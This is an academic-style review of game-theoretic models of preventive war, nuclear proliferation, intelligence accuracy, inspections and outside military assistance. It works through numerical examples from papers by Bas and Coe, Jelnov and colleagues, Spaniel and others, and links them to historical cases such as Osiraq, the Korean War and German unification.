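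Whether it attacks a programme that it knows to be in the late stage depends on a condition. Scale the yearly prize to 1, and let p be the observer's chance of winning a war now and p_n its chance once the target has the weapon. The yearly costs of war are c_A for the observer and c_B for the target, λ is the target's yearly chance of finishing, and δ is the weight each side gives to next year relative to this one. The observer attacks if

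p − c_A + [δλ/(1 − δ)] × (p − p_n − c_A − c_B) > 1.

The 1 on the right is the whole of this year's prize. A target that expects to have the weapon soon will accept terrible terms in the meantime, so the observer can gain a lot by waiting. If p is 0.9, p_n is 0.55, each side loses 0.05 a year to war and δ is 0.9, the observer attacks when the target's yearly chance of finishing the weapon is above about 0.067, or one in fifteen.

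In an example with the same figures, the target has a 30 per cent chance each year of clearing the early stage, and then a 10 per cent chance each year of finishing. The observer has a 30 per cent chance each year of learning which stage the programme is in. After one year without news, it puts the chance that the programme has reached the late stage at 28 per cent. This rises to 47 per cent after two years and 60 per cent after three. In the model, the observer's best plan is to attack as soon as it learns that the programme is in the late stage, or after three years in a row without news.

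| Outcome for 100 programmes (rounded) | War costs the observer 0.05 a year | War costs the observer 0.03 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Target finishes the weapon first | 14 | 9 |
| Observer discovers the late stage and attacks | 39 | 25 |
| Observer attacks on suspicion, and the programme is in the late stage | 28 | 31 |
| Observer attacks on suspicion, and the programme is still in the early stage | 18 | 35 |

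Surprise proliferation happens when, by chance, a programme succeeds before the observer gets good intelligence about it. The observer was not irrational to wait, and neither side changed its policy.

Crises arise because, as years pass without news, the observer thinks it increasingly likely that the programme has moved beyond the early stage. Its estimate climbs towards the point at which it would attack, but a report that the programme is still in the early stage sends the estimate back to zero. In the first column of the table, such a report arrives at least once in about 36 programmes in 100. The two governments can therefore come close to war several times without either changing its aims.

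An attack on suspicion may turn out to be mistaken because the target, though building the weapon, was further from finishing it than the observer feared. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the mistake is to attack a target that was not building one at all.

Silence doesn't always lead to an attack. If the late stage is easier than the early one, and a target that reaches it has a 0.5 chance of finishing each year, the observer's estimate never rises above 43 per cent. The absence of a test reassures the observer, because a target that had cleared the early stage would probably have tested a weapon by now.

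In both models, a higher share of attacks are mistaken when war is less damaging to the observer. The second column shows such a case, in which the observer waits only two silent years before attacking. The target finishes its weapon less often, but the number of mistaken attacks nearly doubles. The share rises in Debs and Monteiro's model because the target builds less, and in Bas and Coe's because the observer waits less.

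A faster programme can also be less likely to succeed. If the target's yearly chance of clearing the late stage rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the observer's war cost stays at 0.05, the observer attacks after a single silent year. Only 8 programmes in 100 then produce a weapon, down from 14, and the observer attacks 62 while they are still in the early stage. A small increase in speed makes success more likely, because it doesn't change how long the observer waits. Slowing a rival's programme can therefore backfire if it leads the observer to wait longer.

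### The evidence from nuclear programmes

Coe matches several cases to the paths a programme can take in the model. The Soviet programme of 1945–49 fits surprise proliferation. Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria fit the discovery of a late stage, since each followed the construction of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. Iraq in the 1990s fits the crisis that passes, because inspectors found its programmes still rudimentary. Coe suggests, more tentatively, that Egypt attacked Israel in the 1960s out of fear of its nuclear programme, as an example of a war begun on an estimate. That example is weak because Israel struck first in 1967.

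According to *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, a programme's progress and the intelligence estimates of that progress explain how most encounters between a state seeking nuclear weapons and a potential attacker unfolded and ended. Earlier studies had not found this.

One of the tests covers 22 episodes. A programme that had to start again counts as a new episode, so Iraq's is split at Israel's 1981 strike on the Osiraq reactor and again at the Gulf War. Bas and Coe treat a programme as nearing success when the likely range in the intelligence estimate began at four years or less from success. They had estimates only from the United States, so these mostly stand in for the estimates of Israel and other potential attackers.

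Several codings are judgement calls. Bas and Coe assume that Iraq would have acquired nuclear weapons without the Gulf War. They also assume that the United States seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003, and that it or Israel considered attacking Iran in 2003 and 2005, although the records that would show this are still classified. They exclude the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 because they count them as punishment rather than prevention. The result for considered attacks holds if the assumed ones are dropped, but 22 episodes are few to support a theory in which chance plays such a large part.

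Another risk is that hostility explains both the alarming estimates and the plans to attack, because the United States watches hostile programmes more closely than friendly ones. Bas and Coe partly address this by showing that their results hold when they exclude six episodes, including those of Australia, Brazil and South Korea, in which an attack was arguably never worthwhile for anyone.

The sample can't settle the disagreement with Debs and Monteiro about whether the threat of attack stops states from building weapons, because it contains only states that had a programme. A state that never started one because it expected to be caught and attacked would not appear in the sample.

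### When either side might get the weapon first

In both models, only the target can gain the new weapon. But in *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012), either side can gain a new technology, by chance and outside the control of both. Once one side has it, the other is at least as likely to get it as before, because it now knows that the technology works and may be able to steal the design.

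A state's incentive to attack early depends on how far it expects the balance of power to shift against it. Suppose states A and B would each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war today, and the sole holder of the weapon would have a 0.9 chance. If they are equally likely to get it first, A's expected chance of winning afterwards is still 0.5. If B is three times as likely as A to get it first, A's expected chance falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3, and A has a reason to attack before either side has the weapon.

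Whether A should attack also depends on how long B's lead would last. If A would lose 30 a year while B leads and 60 by attacking now, A should wait if it expects to catch up within a year and attack if it expects to need five.

Expecting war later also makes war now more likely. This doesn't happen in Fearon's model, where power shifts in only one direction. When it can shift either way, both sides may foresee that whoever gets the weapon first will provoke a war. Waiting then only postpones the damage from fighting, so there is less to lose by starting early.

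Bas and Coe apply this to muskets in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, where Māori tribes with newly acquired firearms tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them. They argue that the motive was partly preventive, since European ships might supply the other tribes next. They also ask why President Truman let the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb, when in 1946 he had written himself a note about dropping one on Stalin. They answer that Washington expected the Soviets to need much longer than they did. In the model, governments act on the shift in power they expect, so a state can fail to foresee a large shift or fight to prevent one that would never have come.

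These are illustrations rather than tests. The model also assumes that neither side can stop trying to build the weapon and that each knows the other is trying, so it covers cases where a state hides its progress but not those where it hides that it is trying at all.

### More than one observer, attacks that fail and unknown costs

Both theories have a single observer, but a nuclear programme usually worries several governments. If two observers with the same costs decide separately in the earlier example, where an attack costs 10 and the target can hide completely, the chance that at least one attacks must still be 0.9 to deter the target, so each must attack with probability 0.68. But each now hopes the other will attack, and so attacks only if the chance that the target is building is at least 0.63. The target builds 63 per cent of the time instead of 20, and ends up with a weapon in about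 6 cases in 100 instead of 2. If everyone expects one particular state to attack, the figures are the same as with a single observer.

The example also assumes that attacks work. Suppose an attack stops only half of the programmes it hits. A target that is sure to be attacked still has an even chance of gaining 40 by spending 4, so it always builds. The observer knows this, so it always attacks. No attack is mistaken, because every target is building, but half the programmes succeed. With these numbers, attacks must stop at least nine programmes in ten before the target has any reason not to build.

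Real attacks on hidden programmes may well fall short of that, since an observer unsure whether a programme exists is unlikely to know where all of it is. Invading the whole country would be more certain to work but would cost far more than 10. Debs and Monteiro allow the target to recover and try again, whereas in Bas and Coe's model a war ends the contest for good. Coe's early version explicitly leaves out limited strikes and containment.

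All three papers assume that each side knows the other's costs. Without that knowledge, the equilibrium in the example is fragile. A target that puts the chance of attack at 0.8 instead of 0.9 expects 8 from building, twice what it spends, so it builds for certain. Governments also find it hard to forecast what a preventive war will cost them, and that cost determines how strong their suspicion should be before they act.

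The political scientist William Spaniel, who criticised Debs and Monteiro's theory on the blog Duck of Minerva, argues that the cost of building matters too. An observer can offer the target good enough terms in advance that finishing the weapon wouldn't be worth the expense. In the example, where building costs 4, the observer would have to concede 36, and it would rather risk fighting, which means an average loss of 10. If building cost 32, a concession of 8 would be enough, and both sides would be better off with it. Spaniel argues that inspections help even when they can't prove innocence, because they rule out the cheapest places to build and so make the programme more expensive.

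In their reply, Debs and Monteiro agree that this effect deserves study but put more weight on what inspectors find out. The reply is mostly about whether hidden information explains the 2003 Iraq war. Their own longer model also shows that the more an observer concedes to stop a rival from building, the more it would keep by attacking instead.

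## Does more accurate intelligence make a preventive attack less likely?

Perfect intelligence would deter a rival from pursuing a secret programme and so prevent an attack, but the risk of attack doesn't fall steadily as imperfect intelligence improves. It may hardly change until the intelligence is good enough to deter the rival, and then drop sharply.

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a contest much like Debs and Monteiro's, except that the observer's intelligence can raise false alarms as well as miss a real programme, and a target without a bomb can prove that it has none by opening its sites to inspectors.

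### The model and its threshold

The target moves first. It builds a bomb in secret, stays unarmed but keeps its sites closed, or stays unarmed and opens its sites. If the sites stay closed, the observer receives a report that reads "bomb" or "no bomb". The report is correct with probability α, whether or not there is a bomb. Both sides know α, which lies between 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) and 1. The observer then attacks or holds back. An attack always destroys the bomb if there is one.

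| Outcome | Target's payoff | Observer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| Bomb, attack | 0 | w2 |
| No bomb, sites closed, no attack | w1 | 1 |
| No bomb, sites closed, attack | r1 | r2 |
| No bomb, sites open | w1 − c | 1 |

Here r1 is smaller than w1, r2 is smaller than w2, and all four lie between 0 and 1. The observer would therefore rather attack an innocent target than leave a bomb alone.

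Inspection brings the target harms such as lost standing at home, and only the target knows their total size, c. An innocent target loses w1 − r1 in an attack. A target whose c is smaller than that loss would open its sites if it were certain that an attack was coming, while one whose c is larger would rather suffer the attack.

Suppose the observer simply did what its reports said. A target that built a bomb would escape only if the report was wrong, so building would be worth 1 − α. Staying unarmed behind closed doors would be worth αw1 + (1 − α)r1. The two are equal when (1 − α)(1 − r1) = αw1, which gives the threshold accuracy:

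α = (1 − r1) / (1 − r1 + w1).

Below the threshold, attacking after every "bomb" report and never after a "no bomb" report would not deter the target from building. The observer has to make building riskier, so in equilibrium it attacks after every "bomb" report and some "no bomb" reports. Above the threshold, that policy would deter the target completely. But then every "bomb" report would be a false alarm, and the observer would have no reason to act on it. In equilibrium the observer therefore ignores some "bomb" reports and never attacks after a "no bomb" report, while the target occasionally builds.

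The threshold depends only on the target's payoffs. It is high for a target that wants the bomb badly and gets little from anything else. If r1 and w1 add up to at least 1, the threshold is at most 0.5, and the observer is cautious even with poor intelligence.

### A worked example

In the paper's example, r1 is 0.1, w1 is 0.15, r2 is 0.2 and w2 is 0.7. Nine in ten targets are high-cost, and inspection costs the rest 0.015. The threshold is 0.9/1.05, or about 0.857. The paper gives 0.818, which would be right if w1 were 0.2.

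The observer gains 0.7 by attacking a target that has a bomb and loses 0.8 by attacking one that doesn't. It is therefore willing to attack if it thinks the chance of a bomb is at least 0.8/1.5, or 53 per cent.

At an accuracy of 0.8, below the threshold, low-cost targets open their sites. High-cost targets build 82 per cent of the time, which leaves the observer exactly 53 per cent sure of a bomb even after a "no bomb" report. It attacks after 37.5 per cent of those reports. A target with a bomb faces an attack with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.875, and a closed target without one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The overall chance of attack is 0.9 × (0.82 × 0.875 + 0.18 × 0.5) = 0.73.

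Jelnov and colleagues call it disturbing that the observer still attacks 37.5 per cent of the time when a closed target has no bomb and the intelligence correctly indicates this. But such attacks occur in only about 5 of every 100 encounters, because few of the targets that stay closed lack a bomb.

At an accuracy of 0.9, the paper's formulas give very different results. The target builds with probability 0.08/0.71 = 0.113. The observer receives a "bomb" report with probability 0.113 × 0.9 + 0.887 × 0.1 = 0.19 and attacks after 95 per cent of such reports. The chance of attack is therefore 0.95 × 0.19 = 0.18.

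Low-cost targets now refuse inspection as well. They would get 0.15 − 0.015 = 0.135 by opening their sites, but 0.145 by keeping them closed. The highest inspection cost a target will accept is 0.025 at an accuracy of 0.8 and 0.005 at 0.9. The paper prints 0.333 instead of 0.025, but low-cost targets open their sites at an accuracy of 0.8 with either number.

The same formulas give these results for 100 encounters:

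| Accuracy | Target builds | Observer attacks | Attacks on targets without a bomb | Bombs left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intelligence | 48 | 81 | 38 | 5 |
| 60% | 57 | 78 | 28 | 6 |
| 80% | 74 | 73 | 8 | 9 |
| 85% | 87 | 77 | 3 | 12 |
| 90% | 11 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 95% | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Almost all the improvement comes at the threshold, where the chance of attack drops from 77 to 26 per cent. An observer that raised the accuracy of its intelligence from 60 to 85 per cent would make far fewer mistaken attacks, but it would attack about as often as before and leave twice as many bombs intact.

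The chance of attack even rises a little as accuracy increases from 80 to 85 per cent, because low-cost targets stop opening their sites once accuracy passes about 84 per cent. In Jelnov and colleagues' formulas, the observer's payoff also falls slightly at this point, from 0.66 to 0.63, because targets that used to prove their innocence no longer do. This is an exception to their claim that the observer does better when its intelligence is better.

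Mistaken attacks also become more common just above the threshold, rising from about 2 to 12 in 100 encounters, because many more innocent targets have closed sites. Each of these targets is in no more danger than before. An observer with excellent intelligence attacks rarely, but its attacks are quite likely to be mistaken. At 90 per cent accuracy, nearly half of all attacks hit a target without a bomb, compared with about one in nine at 80 per cent.

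### Doubted alarms, bolder targets and closed sites

When intelligence is 80 per cent accurate, a report that the target has a bomb has a 95 per cent chance of being right. At 90 per cent accuracy, that chance falls to 53 per cent because far fewer targets build bombs. This result assumes that intelligence can both miss real bombs and report bombs that don't exist. In Debs and Monteiro's model, there are no false alarms, so the observer could be certain that a reported bomb was real.

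In this example, attacks fall mainly because targets build bombs less often. The observer's doubts explain little of the fall, since it still acts on 95 per cent of "bomb" reports at an accuracy of 0.9, and on at least 85 per cent however accurate its intelligence becomes. The doubts would matter more if the target were happier without a bomb (a higher w1), because the share of "bomb" reports that the observer ignores approaches w1 as its intelligence approaches perfection.

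Below the threshold, better intelligence makes the target more likely to build. The observer always attacks after a "bomb" report in this range, so better intelligence catches more bombs. But it also makes the observer less willing to attack after a "no bomb" report. An undetected bomb therefore survives 27 per cent of the time at 60 per cent accuracy and 93 per cent of the time at 85 per cent accuracy. The observer will attack after a "no bomb" report only if it still thinks a bomb is likely enough, and as reports become more accurate, targets have to build more often for it to think so.

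This result relies on both sides randomising at exactly the right rates, and it is hard to imagine a government building more bombs because its rival's spies had improved. The threshold is more believable because it comes from a simple comparison between what the target gets by building and what it gets by staying unarmed.

A target can also gain from its rival's better intelligence. In the example, a high-cost target's payoff rises from 0.125 at 80 per cent accuracy to 0.145 at 90 per cent, because it faces fewer attacks. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that such a target might want to leak information to its rival. Leaking makes sense only before the target has decided whether to build, since a target that already has a bomb wants the reports to be wrong. The gain is small in this example because the payoff cannot rise above 0.15.

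Accurate intelligence can also replace inspections. An innocent target has less reason to accept the burden of an inspection when its rival will probably reach the right conclusion anyway. If the intelligence is accurate enough, every target refuses inspection, so refusal is not a sign of guilt. The paper suggests that Saddam Hussein's refusal to cooperate fully in 2003 fits this pattern.

High-cost targets never open their sites to inspection, because Jelnov and colleagues assume that such a target would rather be attacked than inspected. This assumption is easier to accept for a strike on a few facilities, the case they have in mind, than for an invasion.

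### When the observer attacks only the unarmed

In the 2017 model, the observer attacks because it fears that the target has a bomb, but for some governments a bomb would be a reason not to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a target that can try to develop advanced weapons and an observer that may be one of three types. Doves never attack an unarmed target, hawks attack even if the target is armed, and opportunists attack an unarmed target but normally leave an armed one alone. The model has no spying, and the only source of information is inspectors who never make mistakes. The target decides whether to admit them.

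If inspections always reveal the truth, opportunists attack every target that turns out to be unarmed, so targets always try to arm. If the sites stay closed, the possibility that a target is armed deters some opportunists even when it has no weapons, so it has less reason to pay for a weapons programme.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the observer's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 3, and the target's weapons would inflict a loss of 4 on the observer in a war. If the observer leaves those weapons alone, it loses 1 if the target is a normal state and 11 if the target might share them with terrorists. One target in ten is of the second kind. A weapons programme succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the weapons would spare the target 80 per cent of the damage from an attack. A programme costs the target 60 per cent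 of the damage it can expect the programme to prevent in a war.

| Result in 100 encounters | Inspections always reveal the truth | Sites always closed |
|---|---|---|
| Target is armed | 80 | 47 |
| Observer attacks | 35 | 60 |
| Chance of attack if the target is unarmed | 75% | 60% |
| Chance of attack if the target is armed | 25% | 60% |

Closed sites protect unarmed targets, but they expose armed ones to attacks by opportunists who would hold back if they knew about the weapons. In this example, every kind of observer prefers the sites to stay closed, because fewer targets then arm, while the target would rather have inspections. An armed target still won't reveal its weapons on its own, because the observer would think it was the kind that might pass them to terrorists, and would be more likely to attack.

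The benefit of ambiguity to the observer depends on the cost of weapons. If a programme is so expensive that a normal target wouldn't pursue it under full inspection, the observer gains nothing from ambiguity.

Baliga and Sjöström also let the observer speak first. In some cases, opportunists demand inspections even though the demand makes the target arm, because they want to know whether it is safe to attack. Doves and hawks have already decided whether to attack, so both send conciliatory messages to discourage the target from arming. A target that receives such a message therefore can't conclude that it is safe from attack.

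The two models have opposite implications for openness because the weapon affects the observer's willingness to attack in opposite ways. Jelnov and colleagues' model suits an observer that would attack because of the weapon. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the opportunist wants to attack anyway, and only fear of the weapon stops it.

### When the target wants to be attacked

In *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018) instead add a target with a different motive. This target, called a provocateur, wants to be attacked if it has no bomb, because an unjustified strike on its weapons sites would win it sympathy at home and abroad and discredit the attacker.

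A provocateur benefits from its rival's mistakes, so it loses when the rival's intelligence improves. In one of the paper's examples, the observer knows that it faces a provocateur. Raising the accuracy of the observer's intelligence from 75 to 90 per cent cuts the chance of an attack on a target without a bomb from 0.20 to 0.09, and lowers the provocateur's payoff from 0.13 to 0.105.

The observer usually can't tell what the target wants. In another example, the intelligence is 90 per cent accurate and 14 per cent of targets are provocateurs. The rest want to avoid an attack, but opening their sites is worth only 0.05 to them. The formulas give the following behaviour:

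- Provocateurs never build. They keep their sites closed and wait.
- The other targets build 98 per cent of the time.
- The observer attacks after every "bomb" report and after half of the "no bomb" reports.

The observer attacks in about 87 of 100 encounters, compared with 18 in the 2017 example at the same accuracy. In about 6 of the 100, it attacks a provocateur despite correct intelligence that the provocateur is innocent (0.14 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.063, though the paper gives 0.072).

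Provocateurs account for few of these attacks. The difference arises mainly because the other targets gain so little from peace that they value even a 5 per cent chance of keeping a bomb just as highly. Provocateurs matter because they give the observer a reason to doubt that a closed site hides a bomb.

The paper emphasises that an observer may attack a target its intelligence has cleared even if that intelligence is almost perfect. But the more accurate the intelligence, the rarer provocateurs have to be and the less the other targets have to gain by opening their sites. In the example, raising the accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent, with the other numbers unchanged, would be enough to stop the observer from attacking after "no bomb" reports.

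### When the accuracy itself is secret

In the 2017 and 2018 models, the target knows exactly how accurate its rival's intelligence is, which governments try hard to hide. In *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption* (Biran, Ma and Tauman, 2019), only the rival knows the accuracy, while the target knows how likely each level of accuracy is.

The threshold then applies to the accuracy that the target expects on average. If the target expects good intelligence, it seldom builds, so an observer with poor intelligence can do best by never attacking, even after a "bomb" report. If the target expects poor intelligence, it builds often, and an observer with poor intelligence may attack regardless of the report. A reputation for good intelligence can therefore deter the target from building even when the intelligence is bad. The observer also no longer has to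 randomise, because the target's uncertainty about the accuracy already makes an attack unpredictable.

Biran and colleagues also let a target that is building a bomb jam the observer's intelligence, and find that better jamming makes the target worse off. In one of their examples, the accuracy of the observer's intelligence is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. A jamming technology that works half the time raises the chance that a closed target builds from 0.67 to 0.77, but cuts the target's payoff from 0.25 to 0.21. The observer responds to the jamming by attacking even after a "no bomb" report if the accuracy of its intelligence is below 0.69. Targets also become more willing to accept inspection, and do so even if it lowers their payoff by up to 0.094, instead of 0.05.

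The target would be better off giving up jamming if it could prove that it had. This result depends on the paper's simplifying assumption that the observer knows how well the jamming works. A jammer the observer didn't know about would not provoke these extra attacks.

All these models also fix the accuracy of intelligence before the contest begins. In practice, an observer can spend more on satellites and spies, and a target can dig deeper tunnels. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that a later version could let the observer choose its accuracy by weighing the benefit against the cost. In the 2017 example, the observer's payoff would rise from 0.63 at 85 per cent accuracy to 0.89 at 90 per cent, so investing enough to pass the threshold could be worth a lot.

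However, the observer would have to know the threshold, which depends on how much the target wants the bomb. If w1 were 0.05 instead of 0.15 and r1 were 0.03 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be 0.95, and intelligence that was right 90 per cent of the time would no longer be good enough. Analysts can count buildings and missiles in satellite images, but the images are much less help in judging how much a closed government wants the bomb.

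## How does help from an outside power change the bargain?

In the examples so far, each state has bargained and fought with its own resources. Many states can also expect a patron to send weapons, pay for the war, share intelligence or join the fighting. Such help can change the odds of winning, the costs of fighting, a coming shift in power and what the rival can infer. These effects can work against each other, so sending arms may prevent a war in one case and cause one in another.

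### Help that both sides can see

In the single-prize example, giving B arms or money for its war costs lowers the most A can demand from 70 to 60. If A knows about the help, it asks for less and there is still no war. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) credits this argument to Cetinyan, who applied it to minorities with foreign backers. In his view, outside intervention should mainly affect the terms of a settlement, not the chance of war.

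Outside help may also change the terms less than the patron's spending suggests. Biddle, a political scientist who studies how the United States trains, advises and equips allied armies, argues that small missions usually bring small gains, partly because the patron and the protégé want different things.

### Help that removes a reason to attack

Outside help can prevent a war when it reduces a coming power shift. In the two-year example, the prize is worth 100 a year and A, the declining state, expects 130 from attacking now. If A's chance of winning will fall to 0.1 next year, it can get at most 120 from peace, so it attacks.

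Suppose a patron promises A arms that will keep its chance of winning a war next year at 0.3. A can then get up to 140 from peace, as in the earlier case of a milder shift, so it no longer has a reason to attack. The arms also benefit B, because it gets at least 60 from a deal and expected only 50 from the war.

Whether the arms discourage A from attacking depends on when they arrive. If they also raised A's chance of winning today, from 0.7 to 0.9, an attack would be worth 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170, while peace would still bring at most 140. A would then have more reason to attack than it had without help.

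A also has to trust the patron to deliver the arms. If A thinks they will arrive with probability x, it can get at most 120 + 20x from peace, so it waits only if x is at least 0.5.

Help for the rising side has the opposite effect, whether it is rifles, nuclear technology or AI chips. A rising state can offer to give up its own weapons but not those a patron may send later. Chadefaux includes third parties among the reasons states may find it not worthwhile to bargain over future power.

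### When safety makes a protégé bolder

Spaniel and Savun (2024), in *Less Is More*, agree that assistance can solve the commitment problem, but they add private information to the model. They find that in many cases a protégé that has escaped the commitment problem takes greater risks in bargaining, which makes war more likely. They also use mechanism design, which looks for limits that hold under any bargaining procedure, and find cases in which no help the patron can send will rule out war.

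A variation on the two-year example, with invented numbers, shows how both results can arise. Suppose A holds the prize this year, and B can defend itself but cannot attack until next year. A can attack now and expect 130, or keep this year's 100 and make a final demand next year. Without help, A's chance of winning next year would be 0.1. A patron's arms will reach A by then, but B may have a countermeasure that halves their effect. B knows whether it has one, but A does not.

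If the arms add at most 0.1 to A's chance, A can count on only 25 next year, so it attacks now. If they add as much as 0.3, A's chance next year will be 0.4, or 0.25 if B has a countermeasure. A can then demand 35 next year and be sure that B will accept. It could also demand 50, but B would refuse if it had the countermeasure. If there is an even chance that B has one, demanding 50 brings A only 32.5 on average, so A demands 35 and there is no war.

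Arms that add up to 0.5 widen the gap between the two cases. The safe demand now brings A 45, while the risky one brings either 70 or a war worth 25, an average of 47.5. Because that average is higher than 45, A makes the risky demand, and war follows half the time.

| Most that the arms can add to A's chance next year | Probability of war if a countermeasure is 50% likely | Probability of war if a countermeasure is 30% likely |
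|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the right-hand column, no quantity of these arms keeps the peace, because any shipment large enough to stop A from attacking this year also tempts A to gamble next year.

Spaniel and Savun warn that expanding military assistance can backfire even if the statistical record seems to favour it. The middle column shows how this could happen. A patron that saw war disappear as it raised its help from 0.1 to 0.3 might well go on to 0.5. To find a safe amount, if one exists, it would need to know how its protégé rates the enemy's defences.

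A patron can also try to restrain its protégé by making the help conditional. If A lost the arms whenever it demanded more than 45, it would have no reason to gamble. But carrying out that threat would mean abandoning A just as it faced a war. Less drastically, the patron can leave its promise vague. Meirowitz and colleagues cite Benson's observation that many alliances seem deliberately ambiguous, which gives junior partners less reason to provoke conflicts. However, a vague promise may not reassure a declining state. In the earlier example, A attacks at once if it thinks the help has less than an even chance of arriving.

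The effect also depends on which side receives the arms. In the table, they go to the side that is unsure of its rival's strength. Spaniel (2020), in *Power transfers, military uncertainty, and war*, finds that arming the side whose strength is unknown can make war less likely, because weak and strong states then behave more alike.

In the earlier example, A makes one offer to a rival, B, that is equally likely to be weak or strong. A would win a war with probability 0.7 against a weak B and 0.4 against a strong one. Without outside help, A offers 20, which a strong B refuses, so they fight half the time. Suppose a patron's arms cut A's chance against a weak B to 0.5 but add nothing to a strong B. A weak B now accepts no less than 40, and a strong one still wants 50. Offering 40 would bring A 45 on average, less than the 50 it keeps by offering enough to satisfy both types. A therefore offers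 50, and there is no war.

### Arming in the expectation of help

A state that expects a patron to help it may change how much it arms. Meirowitz and colleagues study a challenger, B, that can arm in secret before its rival, A, makes it a single offer. In their model, both sides foresee how outside help will change the odds, costs or damage, and the patron is not a player.

Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 100, which a war would reduce to 70 if B had armed and to 80 if it had not. B would win with probability 0.4 if armed and 0.1 if unarmed, so it expects 28 from war if armed and 8 if not. Arming costs B 10. In equilibrium, B arms 40 per cent of the time, and A offers 8 half the time and 28 the other half. They fight when B has armed and A offers 8.

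| Help that both sides expect | B arms | A makes the low offer | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| A patron pays half the cost of arming | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Advisers raise an armed B's chance from 0.4 to 0.45 | 44% | 43% | 19% |
| A patron raises an unarmed B's chance from 0.1 to 0.15 | 35% | 63% | 22% |
| Aid reduces the damage by 10 in any war | 53% | 43% | 23% |

Cheaper arms make war less likely because A, knowing that B can arm more easily, makes the generous offer more often. A partial embargo that raises the cost of arming from 10 to 15 makes war more likely, with a probability of 30 per cent. If the embargo raises the cost above 20, there is no war, because B never arms and A knows this.

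Meirowitz and colleagues conclude that discounted American arms sales to Taiwan can promote peace, but only if Beijing notices the discount and responds with better offers. If A in the example ignored the subsidy and kept making the low offer half the time, B would arm every time and the two would fight in half of all cases.

Humanitarian donors usually intend their aid to reduce the damage of war, but such aid makes war more likely here because an armed B now has more to gain from fighting. Under the formula given by Meirowitz and colleagues, the probability of war still rises to about 23 per cent if aid reduces the damage only when B has armed. The formula therefore does not support their suggestion that donors could avoid the problem by concentrating on the most destructive wars.

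In the fourth row, help for an unarmed B makes war more likely, which also seems to contradict Spaniel's result. In his case, however, B's strength was fixed. Here, B can count on the patron, so it arms less often, and A responds by making the low offer more often. A patron therefore has to consider whether its protégé can still adjust its own forces once it learns that help is coming.

### Why alliances seldom provoke an attack

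A new alliance can shift power suddenly and substantially, and the state it is aimed at often sees it coming. In *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, Benson and Smith (2021) ask why such states rarely attack before the alliance takes effect.

In their model, two states try to bring an alliance into force, which succeeds each year with probability r. If it has not yet succeeded, they offer their common enemy a settlement, and the enemy accepts or attacks. An attack blocks the alliance. Let w be the enemy's share from a war today, w′ its share once the alliance is in force, and δ, as before, the weight on next year. The allies cannot buy the enemy off if

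r > (1 − δ)(1 − w) / [δ(w − w′)].

Suppose the enemy could secure 40 out of 100 each year by fighting today but only 20 after the alliance takes effect, and δ is 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.06/0.18, or one third. If r is 0.2, the allies can keep the peace by leaving the enemy 76 a year until the alliance takes effect and 20 a year afterwards. If r is 0.4, even the whole prize would not compensate the enemy, because the good terms would probably end too soon. The enemy attacks unless the alliance takes effect immediately, so the probability of war is 0.6.

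Once r is above one third, forming the alliance faster makes war less likely. At r = 0.9, the enemy would still like to attack, but nine times in ten it is too late. The allies can also remove the risk of war by settling for a weaker alliance. At r = 0.4, an alliance that left the enemy 24 a year instead of 20 would be weak enough. Benson and Smith show that allies often prefer such limits.

The main case is German unification in 1990. The Soviet Union accepted a united Germany in NATO in return for concessions that included large loans. Limits on NATO troops and the timetable for the Soviet withdrawal helped make the deal possible. Communist China, by contrast, attacked in 1954, shelling islands held by the Chinese Nationalists. Many scholars see this as a failed attempt to block an alliance between the Nationalists and the United States.

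Benson and Smith also examined the wars of 1817–2007 and found little evidence that any began as a preventive strike against a coming alliance. This fits their theory, but we would also expect it if most alliances added little power, or if the enemy were usually too weak to attack with or without concessions. They wrote a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which Moscow justified partly by the prospect of Ukraine joining NATO.

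### Fighting to win a patron

The discussion so far assumes that the patron has already decided to help. A state that still has to persuade a patron may have a reason to fight that has little to do with the prize in dispute. *Fighting to Be Friends* models a patron that worries about investing in an ally that will later desert it. The prospective ally can show that it cares enough to be reliable by refusing a common rival's offer and fighting.

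In the single-prize example, A expects 50 from war and B expects 30, which leaves 20 to share if they settle. Suppose fighting A would also win B an alliance with a patron, which B values at 15. B now needs 45 to settle, and A can still avoid war by offering more. If the alliance is worth 25, B needs 55 and A still needs 50, so a prize of 100 cannot satisfy both. A and B know each other's strength and costs, and neither expects a shift in power, but the patron's uncertainty leads them to fight.

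The article's main case is China's entry into the Korean War, which Slantchev used to explain why a strong state might hide its forces. Stalin doubted that Mao would ever stand up to the Americans and treated Korea as a test. When Stalin asked for five or six divisions, Mao sent nine, knowing they would at first have no Soviet air cover. For eight months after intervening, China rejected every third-party proposal for direct talks, which is hard to explain if Mao only wanted to keep American troops away from his border.

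The two accounts are compatible, since China could hide its army from Washington while proving its loyalty to Moscow. But China and the Soviet Union had already signed their alliance treaty in February 1950, so by the autumn Mao was fighting for Soviet aid and trust rather than for the alliance itself. The article also lists the American advance as a motive, and does not claim that China would have stayed out if it had not needed Soviet support.

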